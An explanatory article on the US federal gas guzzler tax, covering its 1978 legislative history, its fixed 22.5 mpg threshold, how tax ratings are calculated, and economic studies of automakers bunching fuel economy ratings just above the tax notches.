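# The US gas guzzler tax and its fixed fuel economy threshold

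## What the gas guzzler tax is and how it came about

The gas guzzler tax is a United States federal excise tax on new cars with low fuel economy. Congress created it in the Energy Tax Act of 1978, and it is now section 4064 of the *Internal Revenue Code*. A manufacturer or importer owes the tax on every car it sells whose model scores below 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg) in a laboratory test. The tax ranges from $1,000 for a car just under that threshold to $7,700 for one below 12.5 mpg. The threshold has been the same since model year 1986, and the dollar amounts since 1991. Light trucks, a federal category that includes pickups, vans and SUVs, have never been subject to the tax. The tax is a long-running example of a legal rule based on a fixed number, a design shared by several recent artificial intelligence laws that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

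The Internal Revenue Service collects the tax from the car company after production for the model year ends, based on how many taxable cars the company sold. Buyers see the amount on the window sticker. In its fact sheet *Gas Guzzler Tax* (2011), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says the tax is meant to discourage the production and purchase of inefficient vehicles. The tax is based on the EPA's combined city and highway mileage figure, which is higher than the mileage on the sticker. It applies to four-wheeled vehicles that run on gasoline or diesel and weigh 6,000 pounds or less unloaded. Ambulances and police cars are exempt.

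### Imported oil and the 1975 fuel economy standards

In the 1970s American lawmakers worried about oil mainly because so much of it came from abroad. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Energy Production and Conservation Tax Incentive Act* (1977), a report on one of the bills that led to the tax, Americans used 8.49 million barrels of petroleum a day in 1955 and imported 1.25 million. By 1976 they used 17.44 million and imported 7.3 million, or 42 percent. Domestic crude production had peaked in 1970, and imports more than doubled over the next six years. The committee also attributed about half of the gap in energy use per person between the United States and Europe to transport, since European cars went further on a gallon and Europeans drove less.

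The first oil shock came in the middle of this climb, when Arab producers embargoed shipments to the United States in 1973 and 1974. (The second came in 1979, after the Iranian revolution and a few months after the tax became law.) Congress responded to the embargo with the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975, which set up the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards. The near-term goal was to double the fuel economy of new cars by model year 1985, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Energy Policy Conservation Act (CAFE standards)*.

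CAFE requires all the passenger cars an automaker produces for a model year to average a set number of miles per gallon, and the company faces a civil penalty if they fall short. The U.S. International Trade Commission explained the calculation for the Senate in *The Fuel Efficiency Incentive Tax Proposal* (1977). The average is a harmonic mean: the total number of cars divided by the sum, over all models, of cars built divided by that model's mpg. For example, if one car gets 10 mpg and another gets 20, they burn 10 gallons and 5 gallons over 100 miles each. Together they cover 200 miles on 15 gallons, so their harmonic mean is 13⅓ mpg, lower than the ordinary average of 15.

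The 1975 act set the passenger car standard at 18 mpg for model year 1978, 19 for 1979, 20 for 1980 and 27.5 for 1985 onwards. It left the standards for 1981 to 1984 to the Secretary of Transportation, who in June 1977 chose 22, 24, 26 and 27 mpg. Light trucks had separate, lower standards from 1979.

Under a fuel economy standard based on a fleet average, a company can sell large, inefficient cars without penalty if it also sells enough small ones, and it can cut the price of the small ones to meet the average. A tax on individual cars prevents this, or at least makes it more expensive.

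### Carter's proposal

President Jimmy Carter presented his energy plan to Congress on 20 April 1977 and sent a draft bill nine days later. One of the plan's goals was to cut gasoline consumption by 10 percent by 1985. It included a standby gasoline tax, which would rise by five cents a gallon for every year in which the country missed its consumption target. It also included a "Fuel Efficiency Incentive Tax", which would tax inefficient cars and give rebates for efficient ones. The Trade Commission's report reprints the draft in full.

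It followed CAFE. The tables in the draft charged nothing at or above 18 mpg in 1978, and that tax-free level climbed each year to 27.5 mpg in 1985. Below it, the tax depended on the extra fuel a car would burn over 100,000 miles:

tax = rate × (100,000 ÷ car's mpg − 100,000 ÷ standard)

The rate rose from 16.16 cents per extra gallon in 1978 to 49.14 cents in 1985. Over 100,000 miles, a 1985 car rated at 22.5 mpg would burn about 4,444 gallons, against 3,636 for one that met the 27.5 mpg standard. The tax on the extra 808 gallons would be $397, whereas a car with the same rating is not taxed today.

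A second clause, headed "Alternative tax", made the link to the CAFE standards automatic. If the standard for any class of vehicle differed from the tax-free level in the bill, the Treasury had to issue a new table that started at the CAFE figure. The clause would have applied almost at once, because the standards the Transportation Department set in June for model years 1981 to 1984 were all higher than the estimates in Carter's draft, which were 21.5, 23, 24.5 and 26 mpg. The clause could also have lowered the tax if the department had relaxed a standard.

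The draft covered light trucks from model year 1979 and measured them against their own CAFE standards. For that year, the standards were 17.2 mpg for most trucks of up to 6,000 pounds and 15.8 mpg for Jeep-type four-wheel-drive vehicles. The average American-built light truck got about 16 mpg, according to the Trade Commission, so the tax would have applied to many pickups. The commission put light trucks at 23 percent of the combined market for cars and light trucks. TTI (1977), a study of the plan's effects on Texas, warned that the state could suffer more than others because its farmers relied so heavily on pickups.

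The rebates went up to $500 a vehicle, and the Treasury was to scale them so that each year's payments roughly matched that year's tax receipts. Cars built in the United States and Canada qualified automatically. Cars from elsewhere qualified only if their government signed an agreement with the United States that protected American manufacturers from any disadvantage. Imports faced this condition because American fleets were less efficient. In 1977, Volkswagen's fleet averaged 30.4 mpg and Toyota's 28.1, compared with 18.4 for General Motors and 16.6 for Chrysler. If all cars had qualified on the same terms, buyers of American cars would have paid most of the tax and buyers of imports would have received a large share of the rebates.

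### How Congress took it apart

On 9 June 1977 the House Ways and Means Committee struck out the rebates, dropped the standby gasoline tax, and postponed the start of the guzzler tax from model year 1978 to 1979. *The National Energy Plan* (1977), a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, mentions the fear that rebates would subsidise foreign compacts at the expense of American cars. Time's *Clean Sweep For Jimmy* gave the same explanation and noted that imports already held 18.7 percent of the market. Two days after the vote, *Carter stands by his energy-saving plans* (1977), in The Press, reported that Ford and Chrysler had urged the committee to weaken the guzzler tax, arguing that it would hit their customers hard.

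The Trade Commission's forecast, finished in July, supported the worry about imports, though the commission assumed that foreign cars would get rebates on equal terms. It projected that with both the tax and rebates, sales of American and Canadian cars in 1985 would be 330,000 lower than under existing law, imports would be 300,000 higher, and 23,000 American car workers would lose their jobs. With the tax alone, sales of American and Canadian cars would be 140,000 lower, imports would be 100,000 higher, and 9,000 workers would lose their jobs. The commission was sceptical of the whole idea, arguing that automakers could already use the earnings from large cars to discount small ones and that the scheme would add little to their ability to meet CAFE.

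The House dropped the link to CAFE as well. It passed the energy package, H.R. 8444, on 5 August 1977, by 244 votes to 177 according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 481*. Three days later the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation summarised the bill for the Senate, in a pamphlet printed with the Senate Finance Committee's *Energy Tax Act of 1977* (1977) hearings. The House had written a separate table for each model year from 1979 to 1985, with the last one to apply indefinitely. The tables started 3 to 5.5 mpg below the CAFE standards, and the staff wrote that the mileage levels were "not tied to any changes" that an agency might make later. Only Congress could therefore change the tax, whereas under Carter's draft a decision at the Transportation Department would have changed it.

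The House version was weaker than Carter's proposal in that it taxed fewer cars, but it taxed the least efficient ones more. Its maximum tax was $3,856 in 1985, while Carter had asked for a maximum of $2,488.

The same bill exempted any truck able to carry 1,000 pounds of cargo, which covered most light trucks. The final act instead excluded every vehicle that the Transportation Department's rules at the time classed as a "nonpassenger automobile".

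The Senate did not want the tax. James Schlesinger, Carter's energy secretary, asked the Finance Committee on 8 August to strengthen the House version so that it would have an effect sooner. Instead, in October the committee reported a bill that left out the guzzler tax and consisted almost entirely of tax credits, arguing that incentives would work better than higher taxes. To do so, it replaced the text of H.R. 5263, a House bill about import duties on bicycle parts. The new text included language on how to spend the revenue from any new taxes that might come out of negotiations with the House.

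Some senators preferred banning inefficient cars to taxing them. According to a press report of the time, reposted under the title *Continuing to Operate a Fuel Inefficient Car Despite Warnings* (2022), Henry Jackson of Washington was among those who presented a minimum mileage rule as a possible alternative to the tax. Donald Riegle of Michigan, who led the opposition, feared that Congress would pass both. His attempt to void the rule failed by 52 votes to 28, but only the tax became law.

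The tax came back in the conference committee, where members of the two chambers settle their differences. The conferees' report, the U.S. Senate's *Energy Tax Act of 1978* (1978), is dated 11 October 1978 and still carries the bicycle bill's number. The Senate accepted it by 60 votes to 17, as Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 1151* shows. House members had no separate vote on the tax because their leaders had combined five energy reports into a single package, which members could only accept or reject as a whole, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1978 Scorecard Vote* (1978). Carter signed the act on 9 November 1978.

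### The threshold's scheduled rise, 1980 to 1986

The conferees kept the House's method of fixed yearly tables but made the tax less strict. It began with model year 1980, a year later than the House had wanted. The House bill would have imposed a $397 tax in 1985 on a car rated at 23.5 mpg, but the act did not tax such a car that year and has not done so since.

The economists Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, reprint the full schedule. Set beside the CAFE standards as they stood in mid-1977, which are also the levels at which Carter's tax would have started, it looks like this:

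| Model year | CAFE standard for cars (mpg) | Threshold of the tax (mpg) | Lowest tax | Highest tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 20.0 | 15.0 | $200 | $550 |
| 1981 | 22.0 | 17.0 | $200 | $650 |
| 1982 | 24.0 | 18.5 | $200 | $1,200 |
| 1983 | 26.0 | 19.0 | $350 | $1,550 |
| 1984 | 27.0 | 19.5 | $450 | $2,150 |
| 1985 | 27.5 | 21.0 | $500 | $2,650 |
| 1986 onwards | 27.5 | 22.5 | $500 | $3,850 |

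The tax tightened over seven model years, from 1980 to 1986. The threshold rose by half, and the charge at any given mileage rose with it. The tax on a car rated at 18 mpg was zero in 1980 and 1981, $200 in 1982, $600 in 1984 and $1,300 in 1986. Because the statute set these amounts years ahead, automakers could see how much tax an unimproved car would incur, and they had both a reason and the time to improve it.

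The tax's threshold stayed below the CAFE standard. The gap was 5 mpg at first, 7.5 mpg in 1984, and 5 mpg again at the end of the schedule. Congress intended this gap because the tax was aimed at the least efficient cars, while CAFE covered the average. The schedule's last table, for 1986, also applied to every later year, and the act neither included a formula for updating the threshold nor required anyone to review it.

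### The 1990 doubling

Congress later made one major change to the tax, in the budget act of 5 November 1990, which replaced all the old tables with a single new one for sales after 31 December 1990. The act exactly doubled every dollar amount from the 1986 figures, so $500 became $1,000, $1,300 became $2,600, and $3,850 became $7,700. It did not change the mileage brackets, so the fuel economy threshold below which a car is taxed stayed the same.

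The 22.5 mpg threshold dates from 1986, though people often date it to 1991. The EPA fact sheet lists the threshold in the first line of a table of rates "in effect since January 1, 1991", but that date is correct only for the dollar amounts. The statute adds to the confusion because the 1990 act deleted the earlier tables, so section 4064 now contains a single schedule and mentions the older ones only in the notes. Sallee and Slemrod describe a phase-in from 1980 to 1991, which is accurate for the schedule as a whole but obscures the fact that the threshold stopped changing five years before the dollar amounts did.

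The remaining amendments concern which heavy cars the tax covers. The 1978 act covered vehicles of up to 6,000 pounds "gross vehicle weight", which includes the heaviest load a vehicle may carry. In 1986 Congress inserted the word "unloaded", which extended the tax to large cars that had exceeded the limit only because of the load they could carry. Congress backdated the change to the start of the tax and exempted only some station wagons from model years 1985 and 1986 with more than six seat belts.

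The 1990 act also changed how the tax applies to limousines. The 1986 amendments had exempted small firms that only lengthened existing cars. The 1990 act ended that exemption, so anyone who lengthens a car counts as its manufacturer, and it made limousines taxable regardless of weight. In August 2005, Congress repealed the rule taxing limousines regardless of weight, effective 1 October. Since then, limousines above 6,000 pounds unloaded have been exempt, but lighter stretched cars can still be taxed. That repeal is the latest amendment to section 4064 in the edition of the U.S. Code published in 2024.

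## How a car's tax is worked out

The tax on a car depends only on its tax rating, a combined city and highway fuel economy figure in miles per gallon (mpg). Federal regulations specify how to average, adjust and round two laboratory results to get this rating. Small details of the calculation matter because a difference of 0.1 mpg can determine whether a car owes $1,000 or nothing.

### From the laboratory to a rating

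The test car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill. It follows two fixed driving patterns, a city cycle known as the Federal Test Procedure (FTP) and a highway cycle known as the Highway Fuel Economy Test (HFET), and each gives a figure in mpg. The combined figure is a harmonic mean, as in CAFE, with a weight of 55 percent on the city result and 45 percent on the highway result:

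combined mpg = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ city mpg + 0.45 ÷ highway mpg)

The combined fuel economy figure is based on the fuel a car would burn in 55 miles of city driving and 45 miles of highway driving. A car that gets 19.5 mpg in the city test and 28.0 mpg in the highway test would burn 2.82 gallons on the city miles and 1.61 on the highway miles. That is 4.43 gallons over 100 miles, or about 22.6 mpg, and there is no tax. If the highway result is 27.5 mpg instead, the combined figure falls to about 22.4 mpg and the tax is $1,000. This example leaves out an adjustment in the regulations that raises ratings slightly, which would be enough for the second car to avoid the tax.

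Each model type has one tax rating, so every car of that type owes the same amount. In the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *Calculation of FTP-based and HFET-based fuel economy, CO2 emissions* gives the method. A model type can contain several "base levels". The Code's *Fuel economy and greenhouse gas exhaust emissions of motor vehicles* defines these by engine, transmission class and inertia weight class (a band of test weights). The model type's rating is the harmonic mean of its base levels' fuel economy results, weighted by each level's share of the manufacturer's projected sales of that model type.

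The sales mix can therefore decide the tax. Suppose a model type has a lighter version at 23.5 mpg and a heavier one at 21.5. If the maker expects the lighter version to account for 60 percent of sales, the average is 22.7 and it owes no tax on either version, although it would owe $1,000 on each heavier car if that version were rated by itself. If the lighter version's expected share is only 30 percent, the average is 22.1 and the maker owes $1,000 on every car of both versions. A manufacturer may also split a model type to highlight an efficient design, which takes the efficient cars out of the average for the rest. The new model type must have its own name on the car and the label, and its own test data.

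### The tax table and the payment

EPA rounds the final rating to the nearest 0.1 mpg, so a car that comes out at 22.45 counts as 22.5 and goes untaxed. The U.S. Code then sets the amount:

| Tax rating (mpg) | Tax per car |
|---|---|
| 22.5 or more | $0 |
| 21.5 to less than 22.5 | $1,000 |
| 20.5 to less than 21.5 | $1,300 |
| 19.5 to less than 20.5 | $1,700 |
| 18.5 to less than 19.5 | $2,100 |
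| 17.5 to less than 18.5 | $2,600 |
| 16.5 to less than 17.5 | $3,000 |
| 15.5 to less than 16.5 | $3,700 |
| 14.5 to less than 15.5 | $4,500 |
| 13.5 to less than 14.5 | $5,400 |
| 12.5 to less than 13.5 | $6,400 |
| Less than 12.5 | $7,700 |

The tax is the same for every car within a row. It differs by $300 to $1,300 between adjacent rows, which gives automakers a reason to slightly improve the fuel economy of a car that falls just below a boundary.

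Companies work out what they owe every quarter, although EPA's fact sheet describes an assessment at the end of the model year. On IRS Form 6197, they enter the number of cars sold in each row of the table, multiply it by that row's tax and add up the results. They report the total on Form 720, the quarterly excise tax return. In Form 6197's example, a manufacturer sells six cars of a model rated at 20 mpg and eight of a model rated at 19.7 mpg. Both models fall in the $1,700 row, so the company owes 14 × $1,700, or $23,800. A company's first use or first lease of a car counts as a sale.

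Importers pay on the same terms, including people who bring in a single car for themselves. In the form's second example, a man who imports a 15 mpg car in August 2023 owes $4,500 and can make a one-time filing. Some imported cars have no rating because their makers never certified them for the American market. According to the IRS guide to excise taxes, Publication 510 (December 2025), an owner who converts such a car to match a certified model may use that model's rating. An owner who modifies the car differently must pay for a separate highway test, since EPA does not require one. Without that test, the IRS presumes that the car belongs in the lowest fuel economy category, where the tax is $7,700. Sales to government bodies and non-profit schools are also taxable, except for vehicles for police, ambulance or firefighting use.

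The buyer does not file anything. EPA regulations require the fuel economy label to state the tax, and *The Taxation of Fuel Economy* (Sallee, 2010) describes the tax as a line item in the sticker price.

### The 1975 procedure and "comparable results"

Congress fixed the test as well as the threshold. The statute requires EPA to measure fuel economy with the procedures it used for model year 1975, including the 55/45 weighting, or with procedures that "yield comparable results". EPA must give notice of any change, other than a technical or clerical one, at least 12 months before the model year begins.

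The CAFE law contains the same requirement, and the main court decisions on it concern CAFE. Chief Judge Wald (1987), in *Center for Auto Safety v. Thomas*, explained that Congress wanted measured improvements to be real gains in fuel economy and not by-products of a changed test. The case began with complaints from General Motors and Ford that changes since 1975 had lowered their results. In 1985 EPA compensated manufacturers for seven kinds of change:

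- distance measurement
- inertia weight categories
- dynamometer controllers
- laboratory humidity
- exhaust gas samplers
- the properties of the test fuel
- energy-efficient oils

Four non-profit groups sued because EPA had refused to correct past results for changes that helped manufacturers. One such change was in the mileage of the cars tested. Most of the 1975 data came from cars with about 4,000 miles on them, but from 1976 EPA accepted some with up to 10,000. A new car's fuel economy improves as it accumulates miles because friction falls. The court held that if EPA corrected past results for changes that hurt manufacturers, it also had to correct them for this one.

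The groups lost on the other change, a new way to set the resistance of the rollers. Technicians let a car coast on a road or track, measured how fast it slowed, and reproduced that drag in the laboratory. This "coastdown" method gave streamlined cars better results than the standard table based on weight, which most manufacturers had used in 1975. The court accepted the higher results without a correction because those cars would use less fuel on the road, and because a method that rewarded streamlining had been available in 1975. The court later vacated its opinion, then reinstated the decision on rehearing. Under the "comparable" requirement, the test equipment can therefore change as long as a mile per gallon keeps the same meaning.

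EPA adjusts a car's measured fuel economy for the energy content of the test fuel. In 1986 it assumed that a 1 percent change in energy content changed measured fuel economy by 0.6 percent. That assumption mattered little while the fuel stayed much the same, but in 2014 EPA decided to move to gasoline with 10 percent ethanol, which has less energy per gallon. It delayed the switch for fuel economy tests until it could work out a new correction. In 2024 it set the factor at 0.81 and required the new fuel from model year 2027, with some exceptions through 2029. Farm and fuel groups argued that the true figure for modern engines was close to 1.0, so EPA's factor would make cars look less efficient than they were.

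In *Texas Corn Producers v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), a federal appeals court struck down the factor, finding that EPA had ignored serious criticisms of its analysis. Judge Smith wrote for the court that the comparability requirement stops EPA from indirectly changing the stringency of either the CAFE standards or "Congress's tax". The disputed difference was about 0.52 percent, or a little over 0.1 mpg at 22.5 mpg, which is enough to move a car across the threshold.

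### The adjustment equation

The tax has its own correction, in section 600.513-08 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. EPA amended an earlier version of the gas guzzler regulation in the same 1985 rule that compensated manufacturers under CAFE, as the history note in EPA's older text shows. The equation has had the same coefficients since 1991. In a shorter but equivalent form, it is:

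FEadj = FE × [c + (0.4487 + 0.5556 × ag) ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 × ag)] + IWg

The terms are:

- **FEadj** is the tax rating, rounded to the nearest 0.1 mpg.
- **FE** is the model type's combined fuel economy before adjustment, to four decimal places.
- **ag** is the model type's highway mpg divided by its city mpg.
- **c** is the "gas guzzler adjustment factor", a constant of 0.0013 for model years from 1986 onwards.
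- **IWg** is a correction for weight classes, which has a formula of its own.

The weight correction is:

IWg = 0.0092917 × SF3 × FE3 − 0.0035123 × SF4 × FE4

SF3 is the share of the model type's sales in the 3,000-pound inertia weight class, and FE3 is the combined fuel economy of those cars. SF4 is the share of sales at a test weight of 4,000 pounds, and FE4 is the combined fuel economy for the 4,000-pound inertia weight class. If IWg is negative, EPA sets it to zero.

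In the main part of the equation, 0.5556 and 0.4487 replace the usual weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The effect is close to raising the city result by 1 percent, lowering the highway result by 0.3 percent, and adding 0.13 percent to the whole. For most cars, this raises the rating by 0.6 or 0.7 percent.

That is enough to change the result in the earlier example. The car with 19.5 mpg in the city and 27.5 on the highway has an FE of 22.437 and an ag of 1.4103. The bracket is 1.0067, so the adjusted rating is 22.59, which rounds to 22.6, and the car owes no tax. If the highway figure were 27.0, the FE would be 22.29 and the adjusted rating 22.43, which rounds to 22.4, and the tax would be $1,000.

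Both results assume a weight correction of zero. If all the cars in the model type were in the 3,000-pound class, the correction would add about 0.2 mpg, and even the car with 27.0 mpg on the highway would avoid the tax. For heavier cars, the adjustment and the rounding together lower the effective threshold to about 22.3 mpg on the raw test results. This effect is small and does not grow from year to year, because the coefficients do not change.

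### Why the sticker shows a lower figure

Drivers usually get fewer miles per gallon than their cars do in laboratory tests. EPA has twice revised the window sticker to account for this, but neither revision changed the tax.

The first came with EPA's *Fuel Economy of Motor Vehicles* (1984), a rule that cut the label figures starting in model year 1985. EPA had more than 40,000 data points on cars in everyday use. It decided to multiply the city result by 0.90 and the highway result by 0.78, after proposing 0.76 for the highway. General Motors argued that drivers were already getting the advertised figure on average. EPA replied that the company was comparing combined city and highway driving with an estimate based only on the city test. Volkswagen objected that a uniform cut was unfair to its cars, whose technology kept the gap between test and road results small, but EPA said it could not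 maintain the data needed for a separate factor for each company.

Automakers also argued that the parts of the 1984 package on relabelling and minimum test data needed 12 months' notice because they could affect the gas guzzler tax. EPA delayed those parts until model year 1986. The two multipliers took effect on schedule because they applied only to the label.

The second revision began with model year 2008. Until then, according to an EPA news release, the sticker figures had relied on the two standard tests and a method last revised in 1984. The new method added three tests, for cold weather, air conditioning in warm weather, and high speeds with hard acceleration. Manufacturers do not have to run all five tests on every model. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) includes equations that estimate a five-test figure from the standard city or highway result, using coefficients that EPA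 derives from past data. The Federal Register notice of the change (2006) states that it does not affect CAFE standards or test procedures. The Department of Energy's *FOTW #1183* (2021) notes that the tax still uses the unadjusted combined rating.

With the 1985 factors, the car that scored 19.5 mpg in the city and 28.0 on the highway in the laboratory would have had label ratings of about 18 and 22, or 19.3 combined. A similar car exactly at the 22.5 mpg threshold would have had a combined label rating of about 19. According to EPA's fact sheet for current labels, fuel economy in typical driving is 70 to 90 percent of the laboratory figure for the city and 70 to 80 percent for the highway. By those percentages, 22.5 mpg for the tax is roughly equivalent to 16 to 19 mpg on a current label.

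A buyer who compares the sticker with the 22.5 mpg threshold will conclude that many untaxed cars ought to be taxed, because the label figures are lower than the laboratory figures used for the tax. EPA directs people to the "Specs" tab for each model on fueleconomy.gov, which shows whether the tax applies. If Congress had tied the threshold to the label, the 1985 label factors would have meant taxing cars with tax ratings of up to about 26 mpg. But Congress set the threshold on the laboratory scale, where it has stayed, so the lower label figures have not reduced the number of cars taxed.

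### Electric, plug-in hybrid and alternative-fuel cars

The tax covers only vehicles "propelled by fuel", and the statute defines fuel as gasoline and diesel. A fully electric car therefore owes no tax, however much electricity it uses.

The Treasury can widen the definition of fuel by regulation, after consulting the Secretary of Transportation, if doing so fits the national need to conserve energy. It can add only products of petroleum or natural gas, so taxing electric cars would take an act of Congress. The IRS guide of December 2025 still describes a taxable car as one with an engine "powered by gasoline or diesel fuel", so a car that runs only on natural gas is also exempt.

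The tax applies to cars that can switch between gasoline and another fuel. If the other fuel is alcohol or natural gas, EPA uses the car's fuel economy on gasoline, so being able to run on ethanol doesn't change the tax. An ordinary hybrid gets all its energy from gasoline, so the normal rules apply.

Unlike battery cars, plug-in hybrids have a gasoline engine, so the definition does not exclude them. The gas guzzler regulation does not specify how far their electric driving should count towards their tax rating. Its dual-fuel provision covers only alcohol and natural gas, and it has no separate provision for cars that also run on electricity from the grid.

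## How automakers respond to the steps in the schedule

The gas guzzler tax has eleven notches, the economists' term for points where a tiny change in a measured quantity causes a jump in tax. There is one at each boundary of the tax table, from 12.5 to 22.5 mpg. If a car is rated at 22.4 mpg, its maker can save $1,000 on every car sold by raising the rating 0.1 mpg. At 21.6 mpg, saving the same amount takes another 0.9 mpg. A company that pays attention to this will improve the first car and may leave the second alone, so ratings should pile up just above the boundaries and thin out just below them, a pattern economists call bunching.

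Automakers' responses to the steps in the guzzler tax can be as small as 0.1 mpg, and finding them takes statistics. Some responses to other tax notches are easy to see. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives the example of Chile, which taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks. Manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with upholstered seats in the back and glass windows instead of panels.

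### What a company can change late in the design

A new car takes several years to design. Sallee and Slemrod divide the process into two stages. In the first, the company chooses the engine, body and main features, and knows the car's fuel economy only roughly. In the second, perhaps a few months before production, it tests prototypes and learns how far the car is from the next notch. By then it's too late for a new engine, but some changes can still add 0.1 or 0.2 mpg:

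- lighter parts
- new programming for the engine and gear changes
- low-friction lubricants
- different tyres
- spoilers, side skirts, reshaped air dams, or "belly pans" that smooth the airflow under the car

The "skip shift" is another device, which forces the driver of a manual car to shift from first gear straight into fourth at certain speeds. Car enthusiasts widely believe that manufacturers install it to reduce the guzzler tax, and other firms sell kits that they say disable it.

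Automakers gain little by repeating the laboratory test until they get a better number, because they must report every valid test and average the results. A company could raise a model type's average fuel economy by selling more of the lighter versions, but Sallee and Slemrod think this would usually cost too much.

Automakers rarely discuss in public how they alter cars in response to the steps in the schedule, but people who had worked for them and EPA officials told Sallee and Slemrod that they do. In 2009, Nissan said publicly that it would alter some models to qualify for the "cash for clunkers" programme, which paid people to trade in inefficient cars for more efficient ones.

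### Ratings around the steps

Sallee and Slemrod's *Car Notches* uses a complete list from the IRS of the models that owed the tax from 1980 to 2009, with fuel economy ratings to 0.1 mpg. From 1991 to 2009, 150 models had a rating ending in .5, just high enough to qualify for a lower tax, while 99 had a rating ending in .4, just short of it. If both endings were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this lopsided in favour of .5 would be 0.0007. Widening the comparison by a tenth on each side gives 295 models ending in .5 or .6 and 200 ending in .3 or .4.

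Ratings ending in .5 might be slightly more common than those ending in .4 anyway if more cars have high ratings than low ones. Sallee and Slemrod allowed for this by fitting curves to the rest of the distribution, and the probability changed only slightly, to 0.0008 or 0.0009.

The full list from 1980 to 2009 has 1,476 entries. In a few early years the notches fell on whole numbers, and Sallee and Slemrod shifted those ratings by half a mile per gallon so that .5 always marks the cheaper side:

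| Rating ends in | Share of taxed models |
|---|---|
| .0 | 10.2% |
| .1 | 9.2% |
| .2 | 9.9% |
| .3 | 8.7% |
| .4 | 7.4% |
| .5 | 12.6% |
| .6 | 11.5% |
| .7 | 12.1% |
| .8 | 8.4% |
| .9 | 10.0% |

If automakers did not respond to the tax, each decimal ending should account for about 10 percent of fuel economy ratings. The surplus at .6 makes sense because an automaker can't always gain exactly 0.1 mpg from a change such as a spoiler or a different set of tyres. The surplus at .7 is harder to explain, and Sallee and Slemrod do not count it as a response to the tax.

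Models that sold well were more likely to bunch just above a notch, on the lower-tax side. Reprogramming an engine costs roughly the same whether the company sells 500 cars or 50,000, while the tax saving grows with every sale. Among models within 0.2 mpg of a notch, those with ten times the sales were about 10 percentage points more likely to be on the lower-tax side. The main exceptions to the bunching were very expensive cars with very low fuel economy that sold in small numbers. Their makers may assume buyers don't care about a few hundred dollars, or even that they like a low rating as a sign of power.

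The evidence was weaker for the prediction that companies try harder to cross a notch that saves them more money. Sallee and Slemrod found no such relationship among the taxed models. It appeared only when they added EPA data that included the $1,000 notch at 22.5 mpg.

Sallee and Slemrod tested whether something about engines or the test, rather than the tax, could explain the extra ratings ending in .5. Using EPA data for 1999 to 2007, they calculated the same rating for vehicles that had no tax to avoid. They found no bunching at .5 among 5,422 passenger cars above the threshold or 3,236 light trucks with the same fuel economy as taxed cars. They also examined 18,045 ratings that regulators used for CAFE, which averages cars together without first rounding each one to a whole number, so a company gets no extra benefit from reaching .5. The decimal endings of those ratings were spread almost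 evenly.

Sallee and Slemrod found bunching in the ratings on window stickers, which EPA rounds to whole numbers, so 29.5 mpg appears as 30. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors had 464 city ratings within 0.1 mpg of a rounding point. Of these, 296 were on the upper side, compared with an expected 232. Automakers evidently make small adjustments to fuel economy to attract buyers as well as to reduce the tax. By comparing this bunching with the bunching around tax thresholds, where the tax savings are known, Sallee and Slemrod estimated that buyers would pay roughly $400 to $750 for one more mpg on the sticker. They warn that this estimate may be too high because the cars subject to the tax sell in small numbers.

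### The threshold itself

The IRS list omits cars just above 22.5 mpg because they owe no tax, so Sallee and Slemrod couldn't use it to count them. Instead, they calculated every car's tax rating from EPA's unrounded test results for 1998 to 2007. To estimate the distribution without the tax, they fitted a curve to the ratings of cars more than 1 mpg from the threshold. Based on the curve, 57 percent of the models within 1 mpg of the threshold would have been above it without the tax, but the actual share was 82 percent.

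The working paper says that "over two-thirds" of the vehicles within 1 mpg of the threshold moved because of the tax, but this does not follow from the percentages. If 43 of every 100 models would have been below the line and only 18 are, then 25 moved, or about 58 percent of those that would have owed tax. The share rises to 71 percent if the missing models left the range altogether, for example because their makers dropped them or replaced them with light trucks. The effect is large on either reading. Sallee and Slemrod put the models that moved at 3.4 percent of the whole car market.

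Sallee and Slemrod plotted horsepower against fuel economy for the cars of 2004 and found a cluster just above the 22.5 mpg threshold. The same plot for 1978, before the tax existed, has no cluster there, so nothing about car technology makes 22.5 mpg a natural dividing line. The fuel economy below which cars were rare also rose with the threshold. Sallee found very few passenger cars below 19 mpg in 1984, when the threshold was 19.5, and very few below 22.5 in 2004.

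Money explains part of this, because meeting the threshold saves $1,000 in tax per car, more than meeting most of the other notches. Sallee and Slemrod suggest that automakers also wanted to avoid an official gas guzzler label, whatever the amount of the tax.

Automakers behaved the same way while the threshold was rising. EPA's unrounded results also cover 1978 to 1983, the last two years before the tax and the first four with it. In 1978 and 1979, a large share of models had ratings that would soon be taxable. When the tax began in 1980 with a threshold of 15.0 mpg, most of the models below that level disappeared. As the threshold rose to 17.0 mpg in 1981, 18.5 in 1982 and 19.0 in 1983, most of the cars that would have been just under each new threshold disappeared too.

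These years are weaker evidence than the later bunching because CAFE had just begun and the second oil shock came in 1979, and both were also pushing fuel economy up. The whole distribution shifted upwards, including cars far from any threshold, and Sallee and Slemrod attribute that general shift mostly to CAFE. They credit the tax with the scarcity of cars just below 17.0 mpg in one year and just below 18.5 in the next. CAFE gives a company a reason to raise its average, but no reason to avoid those particular ranges. The data end in 1983, so they do not cover the last three increases, which took the threshold to 22.5 mpg.

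### Canada's surprise, and a later study of Japan

American automakers knew the US schedule years ahead, but they had almost no warning in March 2007 when Canada introduced a tax of $1,000 to $4,000 on inefficient vehicles, including SUVs and vans, and rebates of $1,000 to $2,000 for efficient ones. Both the tax and the rebates had notches. Companies had already designed and tested their 2007 models, and they had about six months before most 2008 models went into production.

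Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years and found that 766 stayed in the same tax or rebate category, 41 moved to a better one and 5 moved to a worse one. Ordinary technical progress could also produce this imbalance, so they looked more closely at models that had been within 0.3 litres per 100 kilometres of a better category in 2007. Among those whose fuel economy changed, 26 ended up just past the notch and 3 just short of it.

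The study also found that about 28 percent of the models close to a notch improved by at least 0.3 litres per 100 kilometres, compared with 13.5 percent of other models. For improvements of 0.1 litres, the difference was too small to tell from chance. The matching left out many cars whose engine size had changed, so the study would have missed companies that responded with a different engine.

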